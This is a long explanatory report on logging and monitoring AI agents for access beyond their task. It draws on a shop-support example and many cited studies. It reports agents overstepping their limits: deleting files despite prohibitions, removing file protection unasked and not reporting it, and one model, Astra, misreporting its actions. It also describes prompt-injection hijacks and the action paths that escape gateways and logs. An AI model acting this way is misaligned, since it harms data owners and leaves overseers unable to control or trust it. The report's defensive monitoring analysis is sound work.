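The shop could instruct its agent to read only what the current request needs. This is easy and probably helps, but models can still be misled into breaking such instructions. In one of Leong's tests, the standing instructions gave 15 models read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. When given prompts designed to make them delete files anyway, the models called the delete tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, or about 130 times.

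Such rates may also change over time. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 had looser instructions that didn't prohibit deletion. With the same instructions and type of prompt throughout, it called the delete tool in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another. Both versions ran under the same model name, so a customer could test an instruction thoroughly and still get different behaviour later.

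The model receives the shop's instructions and Ana's ticket together, so the ticket's wording can affect what the model does next. A gate compares the account number with an approved list, and that check works the same way however the ticket is worded.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done, so asking such an agent whether it stayed within scope would be a poor check.

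The finding suggests that it is hard to train models to stay within scope reliably, and a company that only writes instructions for someone else's model has less influence over its behaviour than the developer does. Neither article gives a failure rate, and the finding concerns an unreleased model, so it can't show how often deployed agents exceed their scope.

### How much monitoring can permissions replace?

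For some agents, tight permissions could replace much of the monitoring. If the shop keeps passport scans in a separate database and gives the support agent no credential for it, nobody needs to judge whether each read of a scan was justified. Tight permissions also make the remaining monitoring easier. If the agent's token covers only Ana's records, an attempt to open Ben's order produces a denial instead of one more successful read among thousands.

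The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An organisation that followed this advice would have much less to monitor, but the shop's support agent could no longer handle payments.

Smaller restrictions also limit useful work. An agent that can see only Ana's records can't discover that Ben reported the same defect last week. An agent that checks a year of refunds for duplicates needs access to every customer's refunds. In another of Leong's experiments, the strictest setting reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool. People may work around such obstacles, as the NordLayer employee did with a new access token.

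Permissions also need upkeep, since outdated lists can allow too much or too little. Shivakumar and colleagues show that adding a permission can block an action that the old policy allowed. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and its monitor checks the permissions in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the monitor uses up the wider permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the old policy prohibited.

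If $W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of call sequences that the two policies allow, a change preserves existing work only when

$$W_{\text{old}} \subseteq W_{\text{new}}.$$

The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test a checker for this condition. It approved all 21 changes that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke some of it. They chose the changes themselves, so the 30 failures don't show how often real changes break existing work. A change can pass the check and still be unsafe. Raising the quota for sending Alice's report from one to two preserves every old sequence but allows a second email.

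Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how well someone can describe the work in advance. A thousand refunds may all need the same few permissions, so the shop can define them carefully once and reuse them. A request to "improve this codebase" might require almost any file in the project, and permissions broad enough for it will also cover many files the agent has no reason to open.

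## What has to be recorded?

The shop's database logs the read of Ben's order just as it logs the read of Ana's. To see that only Ana's order was relevant to her refund, a reviewer also needs her request, the agent's earlier calls and the text that led it to Ben. Ordinary application logs may contain none of these. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes this problem at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The company's application logs could show an agent's final call to another system without the prompt, retrieved document or tool result that led to it. The article promotes a Datadog product and doesn't report how often this happened, but the gap is plausible because developers designed such logs for programs whose next step they can look up in the code.

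### One entry in a trace

Traces usually consist of spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times. Spans nest, so if the support agent hands work to another agent, that agent's calls appear beneath the handover. This is what a useful entry for the read of Ben's order might contain, with invented values:

| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
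|---|---|---|
| Run and parent run | Run 8812, no parent | Which calls belong together, and did another agent start this run? |
| Position and time | Call 4, 10:42:07, 85 milliseconds | What came before, and how long did the call take? |
| Person | Ana, customer 20417 | For whom was the agent working? |
| Agent | Support agent 3.2, with the exact model version | Which program asked for the call? |
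| Credential | Account "support-db" | Whose authority did the database check? |
| Request | Link to Ana's message about order 4471 | What did the task call for? |
| Tool and arguments | Look up order 4390 | What did the agent ask for? |
| Resource and sensitivity | Order database, personal data | What did it reach, and how sensitive was it? |
| Records returned | One order, customer 19862 (Ben) | What came back, and how much? |
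| Decision | Allowed, "support may read orders" | Did a gate check the call, and under which rule? |
| Tokens and cost | 2,140 in, 38 out, $0.01 | What did the model call behind this step use? |
| Source of the text | Order number found in call 3, a search for similar complaints | What led the agent here? |

A reviewer can often use these fields to distinguish between the causes of an out-of-scope read. In the sample, the agent found Ben's order through a search that nobody had requested, which suggests overreach. If the complaint it found had contained an instruction to open the order, prompt injection would be more likely. If the agent had asked for order 4471 and received Ben's record, the lookup tool would be at fault. The decision field also shows that the permission was broader than Ana's refund required.

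Logs need separate fields for the person, the agent and the credential. Levine and colleagues point out that an engineer's token in a log doesn't show whether the engineer or an agent used it.

Security teams usually depend on developers to record all this. Mandiant found that its workshop clients often didn't know which behaviours to monitor, and it advises security teams to request two kinds of data. One is the order in which agents use their tools, so that the team can spot illogical chains, such as a database read followed immediately by a call to an outside service. The other is token use, because a sudden jump in the ratio of input to output may indicate prompt injection or an attempt to overload the system.

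Recording only the names of the tools won't be enough, though. Ana's refund is itself a database read followed by a call to an outside payment service, so a rule based on Mandiant's example would flag the shop's ordinary work. The team would also need to record each call's arguments and destination. Mandiant does tell teams to start from their own use cases, which would probably reveal the problem.

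### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in traces so that different monitoring tools can read them. Its conventions for generative AI are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, states that the definitions there are no longer maintained. As of 21 August, the new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article from a company that sells AI gateways.

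The versions published before the move cover part of the sample entry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source and the number of tokens. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and a call identifier, but makes the arguments and result optional and off by default. It lists no tool-call fields for the person, the access decision, the sensitivity of the data or the cost.

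A default trace of Ana's refund would therefore show that the agent looked up an order twice, but not which orders. The agent could have read Ana's order and then Ben's, or fetched Ana's twice because it was stuck in a loop. To record the missing details, developers can turn on the optional fields and add their own.

Renaming a field can stop an alert from working without producing an error message. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in each of five successive releases, including a new name for the field that records the model provider. An alert that searches for the old name will stop matching after an upgrade. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing software to keep the old names until the user opts into the new ones. But then two agents in the same company may use different names for the same field, so someone has to test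 each alert against the records that each agent produces.

### Four places to make the record

| Place | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The request, the model's replies, tool names and arguments | What a script does after it starts; actions that don't go through the framework's tools |
| Gateway in front of tools | The content of calls that pass through it | Tools that run inside the agent program, and direct connections |
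| Data store's audit log | Reads and writes that reach the store, whatever their route | The request behind a read, and whether a person or an agent used the credential |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The request, the tool and the content of the data |

Suppose the shop's agent runs a script that checks a year of refunds. The framework may record one successful "run script" call, even if the script opened fifty files. The operating system can record all fifty, but its log doesn't show that anyone asked for a check of refunds.

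AgentSight, a tool that Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built to close this gap, combines the agent's exchanges with the model and the operating system's records. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One such program captures the text going to and from the model at the point where the encryption software handles it in readable form. Another records system events, such as starting a program or opening a file. AgentSight then links events to a model reply by three clues:

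- The process that caused the event descends from the agent's own process.
- The event follows the reply closely, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined trace and explains anything suspicious. In one test, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another test, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop and its cause. Both tests are case studies, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the tool misses an attack or raises a false alarm. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%.

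Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, point out that this linking can miss delayed actions. An agent can create a scheduled job that the operating system runs an hour later, after the time window has closed and in a process that doesn't descend from the agent. Their tool labels each exchange with the model, attaches the label to any file the agent writes, and passes it to any process that later opens that file. In one test, this linked a delayed network connection to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. In another, it traced a command to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a project file.

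AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, while AgentSight slowed the same tasks by 1.7% to 4.5%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels connect unrelated events or miss related ones. They also leave comparing the two tools on delayed actions to future work.

### Which actions a control checks

A gateway or a permission system inside the framework normally logs decisions only for the actions it checks, so its log omits any action outside its coverage. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure these gaps in coverage. With help from AI models, they listed 15 paths by which an agent can act. They also listed eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to enforcement in the kernel. They first worked out in theory which paths each arrangement should check.

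They then built all eight arrangements and replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through a real agent program, without a language model, so that every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers checked the control's log against the sensor's record. They counted an action as checked if it passed through the control, prevented if something else, such as a network filter, blocked it, and bypassed if neither happened. Before each run, they tried an action that the policy had to deny, and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a control that hadn't finished starting would have produced false bypasses.

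On paper, a gateway alone is certain to check only one of the 15 paths, the framework's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. Five paths escape every arrangement outside the kernel:

- file or network operations that a tool's code carries out directly
- requests to another service on the same machine, which may pass them on
- scheduled jobs
- background processes that continue after the tool call ends
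- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent program

In the runs, a gateway combined with the framework's permission system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. These included file writes, new processes and direct network connections. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the three controls would probably have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't run that combination.

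The ActPlane result also shows that a product's position doesn't prove its coverage. A kernel control could in principle have observed the tool calls, but ActPlane wasn't set up to intercept them. The evidence for the wider analysis is thinner, because the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. The runs tested only one of the five paths that escape controls outside the kernel, direct operations. The study also didn't measure whether the controls made good decisions, so a checked action isn't necessarily safe.

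### Why a bypass leaves a clean log

If the support agent reads 300 customer records through a script that connects directly to the database, the gateway's log may contain only the lookup of order 4471 and the refund. Both entries are accurate, but the gateway never handled the script's reads, so the log would look the same if they hadn't happened.

In a more deceptive case reported by Levine and colleagues, Datadog's researchers tested a malicious add-on for a coding assistant. The add-on sent out an access token while the assistant was still preparing the model's input. The model later refused to run the add-on, so anyone who read only the conversation would have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

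To find a bypass, the shop has to compare records from two places. If $D$ is the set of reads that the database logged under the agent's credential and $G$ is the set that the gateway logged, then the reads to investigate are

$$D \setminus G,$$

which means those in the database's log but not in the gateway's. In this case, there would be 300 of them. The comparison is much easier if each call carries an identifier that both systems record. It also depends on the agent having its own credential, because a shared account would fill $D$ with other programs' reads. If the agent used a password it had found, as in the Indian cases, the reads would appear under a different account and $D$ would miss them.

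Entire agents can be missing in the same way. Levine and colleagues found AI applications at Datadog that sent requests to model providers such as OpenAI without using the company's gateway. A list of agents based on gateway traffic would have left them out. The shop therefore needs an inventory of each agent's owner, model version, tools and connected services, compiled from more than the gateway's log.

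### Personal data and secrets

A full trace of NordLayer's coding assistant would have contained a copy of every password the assistant read. Even routine traces can hold personal data. Levine and colleagues found email addresses in both the prompts and the replies of Datadog's agents. Such data can then leak from the log too, and people who maintain software may be able to read the log even if they have no right to read customer files.

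This is partly why OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and replies out by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it suggests storing the text separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a link in the trace. A developer looking into a slow refund could then see the times and tool names, while an investigator with more authority could open Ana's message. Tools like AgentSight need similar rules, since they capture the text of every exchange with the model regardless of the framework's settings.

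An August 2026 post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) recommends removing sensitive data from tool results before logging them. But removing too much makes it impossible to tell which customer's record the agent opened. If a tool returns a passport scan, for example, it would be better to remove the scan and keep the customer number, the type of data and the number of records.

### Storage and sampling

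Agents produce a great deal of text, partly because the program sends the whole history to the model again on every round. If each of $n$ rounds adds $k$ tokens, a log that stores the full input each time will hold

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, compared with $kn$ if it stores only what is new. For a run of 40 rounds, that is about 20 times as much. The standing instructions add to the repetition. They made up 69% of input tokens in the traces that Datadog analysed for a separate report, and a log could store them once and refer to the version in use.

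Many monitoring systems save space by sampling, or keeping only a fraction of the traces. This works well for measuring average speed but poorly for catching rare events. If the shop keeps a random 1% of its runs, there is a 99% chance that it discards the one in which the agent opened Ben's passport scan. Even if the agent did this in 50 separate runs, the chance of keeping none of them would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

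It's safer for the shop to keep a short entry for every tool call and sample only the long texts than to try to keep only the important traces. The program may have to decide whether to keep a trace before it knows if the trace is important. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry lists only one field as important for that decision, the type of operation, and its value is the same for every tool call. The program could wait until the end of the run and then keep any trace with a denial or a sensitive record, but a runaway loop may not end, and the program would have to hold a growing trace in the meantime.

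### Logs that the agent can alter

An agent that can delete files may be able to delete its own log, whether on purpose or during a cleanup. CNCF's post recommends an append-only record, which lets programs add entries but not change or remove old ones. The agent's credential should allow it only to add entries. Zheng and colleagues also argue for making the record outside the agent program, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A sensor in the kernel does this, but it runs on the same machine as the agent, so its entries should be sent promptly to a separate system.

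An append-only log can still contain false entries, such as when a faulty gate logs a refusal but lets the call through. Toyoda and colleagues therefore accepted a logged refusal only when the kernel's record confirmed that the action hadn't taken place.

Entries can also be lost before they reach the log. CNCF's post advises holding spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that the agent doesn't wait for the monitoring system. If that system is unreachable, the agent continues and some of the trace may be lost. This approach is reasonable for timing data and most order lookups. For passport scans, the shop may prefer a tool that opens the file only after it has written the entry.

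## Which signals in the logs show that an agent has gone outside its scope?

The shop's support agent may make thousands of successful reads a day, far more than anyone will review, so a monitor needs rules that pick out suspicious ones. Some rules compare a call with a boundary set in advance, such as a list of approved databases. Others compare it with the agent's usual activity, which takes longer to learn and leaves more room for error. The table lists the signals roughly from strongest to weakest. No study has tested all eight on the same agents, so the order is a judgement about how directly each one indicates a breach.

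| Signal | Catches | Misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests, above all repeated ones | Attempts to pass a boundary that a system enforces | Every permitted read | The task needs a permission that nobody granted |
| Any touch of a decoy | Searches through data or passwords that no task requires | Reads that never reach the decoy | A backup or an audit that reads everything |
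| A resource outside the approved list | Data that the policy excludes but the credential covers, such as passport scans | The wrong record in an approved database | An outdated list |
| A credential the agent was not issued | Found or borrowed passwords | Misuse of the agent's own credential | Two services that share a credential |
| First use of a data source | New behaviour that no list foresaw | Misuse of a familiar source | A new product feature |
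| Unusual volume | Bulk reading | One serious read | A monthly batch job |
| Sequential reading of records | An agent working through the customer list by number | Unneeded records that turn up in a search | An audit in numerical order |
| A sensitive read, then an outbound call | Data that may be leaving | Reads whose results stay inside | An ordinary reply to a customer |

### Refusals and what follows them

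A single access denial is weak evidence that an agent has gone outside its scope. *AC4A* (2026), a proposed access control system for agents, treats denials as part of normal operation, because the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be exploring its options. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks in an environment with a restricted network, mostly read-only system files and no administrator rights. No attacker was involved, yet 675 of 2,051 runs, about a third, had at least one denial. The share was 14.4% for tasks whose standard solution still worked under the restrictions and 67.8% for tasks that the restrictions made impossible. A cluster of denials may therefore mean only that someone gave an agent a job without the permissions to do it.

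Counting refusals is of limited help in detecting that an agent has gone outside its scope. Runs that hit the network restriction recorded 10.5 refusals on average. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security alerts, uses a rule of five denials in ten minutes, which runs like these could easily trigger.

An agent's actions after a refusal are more informative than the refusal itself. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examines coding agents that run into write-protected files. It counts looking up a file's permissions as diagnosis, but changing them to complete the refused edit as a violation. In one run, the agent removed the protection, made its edits and never mentioned having done so. A monitor could look for a refusal followed by a change of permission, credential or tool, and then success on the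 same resource. Success on the same resource matters because many workarounds are harmless. In the restricted runs of two tasks, Davidovich and colleagues found agents building a blocked program from its source code or finding substitute data, all within the restrictions.

Refusals can also expose a hijacked agent whose answers look normal. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text planted on web pages led browser agents to send 103 requests, over 70 runs, for access their tasks didn't call for. The service rejected them all. In one set of 40 runs, 39 still ended with an acceptable answer to the user's question, so the user would have had little reason to complain. The monitor also has to receive the log that records the refusal. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a gate refused a coding agent's attempt seven times. The refusals appeared in the gate's log but not in the log of the simulated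 service behind it.

### Decoys

A honeytoken is a fake record, file or credential with no legitimate use, so any access to it should trigger an alert. The shop could add a fictional customer with a fake passport scan, or leave a fake database password in a settings file. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also suggests listing a fake tool server in an agent's settings and disabling it there. The agent will then never connect to it, but an intruder who reads the settings might.

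A decoy record can raise an alert when something reads it, but a decoy password usually raises one only when someone tries to use it. Nothing in TechRadar's account suggests that NordLayer's coding assistant tried to use the production passwords it read, so a fake password in the same file might not have raised an alert.

Decoys can cause false alarms, though their sellers advertise very few. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), which presents a product from the security company GitGuardian, claims a near-zero rate because normal engineering work gives no reason to touch a decoy. But in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions opened a debugging page and used a decoy key it found there instead, and the system cut it off. This was one run with a small model, so it doesn't give a rate. It does show that an agent can use a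 decoy while doing legitimate work, which a person with a working key would have little reason to do.

Where a decoy is placed also matters. In an exploratory session, an agent found a real leaked key and exported the protected records without touching any of the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then put a decoy key where the leak had been. In 20 sessions, the agent used the decoy 19 times and never got the records. But it also never got them in another 20 sessions in which Ghifiardi had closed the leak and planted no decoy, so it was closing the leak that protected the records, and the decoy added an alarm.

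For the shop, a good place for a decoy is somewhere that a searching agent would look and ordinary jobs wouldn't. A fictional customer is hard to place this way because the yearly check for duplicate refunds reads every customer's record, so the shop would have to exempt that job by name. Someone also has to confirm that the decoys still exist, because they tend to disappear when staff replace or reinstall machines. An untouched decoy doesn't prove that nobody got in, since attackers' agents can sometimes recognise decoys, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that generic decoys stand out because real credentials follow an organisation's own naming habits.

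### Approved lists and issued credentials

*AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) gives log searches that a company can run on its existing systems. One lists the successful requests made by agents' accounts and what each account reached. In Kale's sample result, a coding agent has read stored passwords in a production system. The search covers access that refusal alerts leave out, but it works only if agents' accounts have recognisable names or labels. The approved list also needs enough detail, because if the shop's list says only "customer database", a read of Ben's passport scan would appear to be approved.

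Another of Kale's searches looks for a credential used from any address other than that of the machine that holds it. A match can be harmless, for example when a second internal service shares the credential. The search also can't detect an agent misled by prompt injection, because that agent uses its own credential from its usual machine. To find one of its own agents using someone else's password, the shop needs to do the reverse and compare every login from the agent's machine with the credentials issued to that agent. Kale writes from experience and doesn't report how often any of these searches raise false alarms.

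### One ticket, forty customers

Suppose a support ticket names customer 4411. The agent reads the records of customers 4411 to 4450, one after another, and then sends an email. Its credential covers every customer, so the database permits all forty reads. The shop has planted a decoy record as customer 4430.

| Rule | When it fires | Other records read by then |
|---|---|---|
| The record must belong to the customer on the ticket | Second read, customer 4412 | 1 |
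| No more than four consecutive customer numbers | Fifth read, customer 4415 | 4 |
| No more than 12 distinct records in a run | Thirteenth read, customer 4423 | 12 |
| Nobody may touch the decoy | Twentieth read, customer 4430 | 19 |
| No outbound call after a sensitive read | The email | 39 |
| Alerts on refusals, unlisted databases, unissued credentials or new data sources | Never | 39 |

The rule tied to the ticket fires first because it's the only one that uses the request. If a gate applies the rule before each call, the agent can't open even customer 4412's record. But the shop's software has to identify which customer the ticket concerns, and the rule would also fire if the agent needed to check an old second account belonging to customer 4411.

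The limit of 12 can be applied without knowing what the ticket says, but both it and the rule on consecutive numbers would stop the yearly refund check almost at once. *Data Exfiltration Through AI Agents*, a page from a company that sells a security gateway, calls sequential reading "almost certainly" a sign that an agent is copying the database. That may hold for an agent that handles single tickets, but not for one whose job is to go through the records. A limit per run can also miss a slow fault. If a broken lookup tool returned one wrong customer in each of forty runs, no run would come near the limit, so the shop should also count records per day.

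The read-then-send rule, which Mandiant recommends in a similar form, fires last and, as with Ana's refund, also flags ordinary work. A narrower version looks at what the email contains. *AgentRaft* (2026) labels data when a tool returns it and follows the labels to any outgoing call. If $D_{\text{trans}}$ is the data sent out, $D_{\text{int}}$ the data the user meant to send and $D_{\text{nec}}$ the data the task needs, it raises a flag when

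$$D_{\text{trans}} \not\subseteq D_{\text{int}} \cup D_{\text{nec}}.$$

This test would catch an email containing the addresses of 39 other customers, but it would miss the 39 unneeded reads if the email covered only customer 4411's own order. The difficult part is deciding what the task needs, which AgentRaft leaves to a vote among several language models.

### Building a baseline

The shop could choose the limit of 12 by guesswork, but a baseline gives it a better starting point. Kale suggests recording 30 days of each agent's activity: the services it contacts, the size and frequency of its requests, its active hours and how often it retries. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses such records for two kinds of alert. One fires on a combination that never occurred during the learning period, such as a new reader for a set of data. The other fires on unusual amounts.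 If runs read $\mu$ records on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then a run that reads $x$ records has the score

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

and the shop might investigate any run with a score above 3.

A single baseline for the whole agent can mislead if the agent does several jobs. Suppose that in one month it handles 990 refunds, reading two records for each, and runs ten audits that read 4,000 records each. The average is about 42 records per run. A refund run that reads 40 records is slightly below that average, although it has read twenty times as many as it should. With a separate baseline for refunds, the same run would stand out.

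Separate baselines leave fewer runs in each group, and this creates a problem of its own. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) compares each run with all the others and leaves the run itself out of the average. If the shop didn't do this, an extreme run would raise both the average and the standard deviation that the shop measures it against. Among $n$ runs, no score could then exceed

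$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or about 2.85 for ten runs. An alert set at 3 would never fire, even if one run read the entire database.

The same study also computes scores within a single run, for example by comparing one document with the others the agent processes in that run. This works from the first day because it needs no history, but it can't detect a run that is wrong from start to finish.

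Any baseline also treats whatever happened during its learning period as normal. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) trains its monitors only on healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure, but someone must first know which runs were healthy. A 30-day baseline that began with the NordLayer assistant's first read of the password file would have recorded all ten reads as normal.

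### Why a new version needs a new baseline

A new model or prompt can change how an agent does the same job, even when the database and credential stay the same. The agent may search before each lookup, or fetch whole records where the old version fetched single fields, so the old averages no longer describe it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies this reasoning to test results, treating an agent's reliability profile as ordinarily void if the agent's model, surrounding program or access changes in ways that could alter the tested behaviour.

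Davidovich and colleagues found large differences of this kind. Under their strictest restrictions, the average cost per task rose by 16% for the agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna and by 167% for the one built on Grok 4.5. Tighter permissions can also shift a baseline when the model stays the same. On the tasks that remained solvable, the same agents' successful runs used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens under the strict policy than without it.

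The shop could replay old tickets on a new version before release to get a first baseline, and rely on fixed rules such as the ticket check while real data accumulates. It won't always know that it needs a new baseline, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as in Leong's trials with GPT-4.1. A sudden rise in alerts across many unrelated runs may be the only sign of such a change.

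Security software has long built similar profiles of people, a practice called user and entity behaviour analytics. Some of its methods work poorly for agents. Work at 3 a.m. may be suspicious for an accountant, but a support agent answers tickets all night, so Kale's rule on sustained activity outside business hours would be of little use to the shop. A person may also notice and report a login they didn't make, which an agent generally won't do. An agent can produce enough runs for a baseline in days, but a software release can change its behaviour all at once, which seldom happens with people.

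Microsoft's identity protection service keeps separate lists of warning signs for agents and people. The agent list includes access to unfamiliar resources, a jump in sign-ins and failed attempts to reach unauthorised resources, while the list for people includes activity from anonymous network addresses and suspicious activity that users report. According to the May 2026 documentation, all the agent detections run offline, after the event. They also concern sign-ins and whole resources, so they would probably miss forty reads of the usual customer database after one normal sign-in.

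### How well learned detectors perform

A company can train a detector on examples of normal and hijacked runs instead of writing rules. Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen hijacked run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1, for perfect ranking.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found that detectors scored higher when they had the text of the arguments and results. A detector given just tool names, the length of each result and a coarse numerical code for the arguments scored 0.64. With the text, the same type of detector scored 0.917, and the best one scored 0.975 but flagged about 7% of normal sessions. On a second collection of sessions, the best score was 0.784, with false alarms on 21% of normal sessions.

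The detectors did worst when an attack changed only the arguments of a call, such as a file path. In these cases, which resemble the read of Ben's order, one detector found only 21 of 57 attacked sessions.

Results from a benchmark may not carry over to a company's own agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. None ranked the new sessions better than chance, including a design that had scored 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. When fewer than about half the calls used tools from the training data, the detectors that had looked best became the worst. Hijacks are probably also much rarer in practice than in tests. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true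 one.

Earlier results need the same caution. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks traces against behaviour learned from earlier runs, and it outperformed several general-purpose language models on its own benchmark. According to Abbasi and colleagues, about half of the test samples in that benchmark were anomalies, and the evaluation included no data from another source. The experiments by Zavrak and by Abbasi and colleagues also concern attacks, so they don't show how well a detector would find an agent that exceeded its scope without being attacked. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, only one monitor kept its accuracy across benchmarks, with a score of 0.930. It used a language model to compare each action with the user's request.

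### When the agent belongs to someone else

Services Australia and the Indian organisations couldn't have used a rule tied to the request, because they didn't know what the agents had been asked to do. An agent's trace normally stays with the company that runs it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that, for business agents hosted in the cloud, an outside observer has no realistic way to detect a problem under normal conditions. An organisation whose data the agent reaches is a little better off, but it has only its own access logs to work from.

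Detection may also have to be fast. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's agent found an application's leaked credential in public code, signed in with it, and began taking data from a store of passwords and keys five minutes after starting its search. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded about 28 seconds later, so an alert on the failed requests would have left very little time to act. If the sign-in came from an address the application had never used, an alert on that would have given an earlier warning.

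Decoy credentials suit this situation because they work without any knowledge of the agent or its task. The same article describes a GitGuardian test in which researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. The model declined to use what it found, so the test doesn't show whether a decoy would have raised an alarm. Tracebit, another seller of decoys, ran agents built on five models in an imitation of a company's cloud systems. Its decoys raised alerts in all cases, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Tracebit designed both the decoys and the environment, which probably made detection easier than it would be elsewhere.

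A decoy system can record an agent's working notes as well as its login attempts. Amazon runs a network of decoys, some of which imitate services for accessing AI models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that in autumn 2026, attackers' agents sent these decoys requests that contained such notes. The notes gave Amazon something close to a trace of the campaign, including a list of targets, though the attackers hadn't necessarily breached all of them.

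Decoys can also reveal leaks in places where the organisation has no logs. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials and links. Thieves obtained a couple of hundred of the fake cloud keys and tested some within hours, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. If the file that NordLayer's assistant kept sending to an external AI service had contained a fake password, an attempt to use that password could have revealed a similar leak, although reading the file would not have triggered an alert.

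Rate-based alerts are easier to set up. Kale suggests an alert when one identity makes more than 100 requests a minute for over 30 seconds, or contacts more than three services within a minute. These rules may catch an agent that copies a database record by record, but they depend on telling visitors apart. Many people can share one network address, so a busy office may look like a single fast agent. Request rate also doesn't help when one request returns everything. In Ghifiardi's exploratory session, the agent that ignored the decoys needed only six requests, spread over about a minute, to find the leaked key and export the protected records.

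## How can a monitor judge access that is permitted but that the task does not call for?

In the example of the forty customers, the rule tied to the ticket worked because the ticket contained a customer number. Many requests don't define their scope so clearly, and the call alone doesn't show whether it is in scope. Looking up Ben's order, 4390, is out of scope during Ana's refund but in scope when Ben asks about his own delivery, so a monitor has to read the request to tell the two apart.

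*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 test tasks built around this problem. In one, a client asks an agent to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can obtain a code from a restricted ticket. The account can't open the ticket, but a helper function on the same site lets the user take over the ticket and then read it. In one version of the request, the client allows any method, and in another, the client tells the agent not to change who owns a ticket. The same call to the helper function is a violation only in the second version.

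### Rules and permissions drawn from the request

If someone can write down the task's boundary, ordinary software can check it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor whose rules name the purpose, destination and field for which an agent may use each protected value. The shop could let its agent use Ana's date of birth to confirm her identity but not send it to the courier. In a small check on replayed calls, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. It detects only exact values and conversions that a developer has registered in advance, so it would miss a paraphrase.

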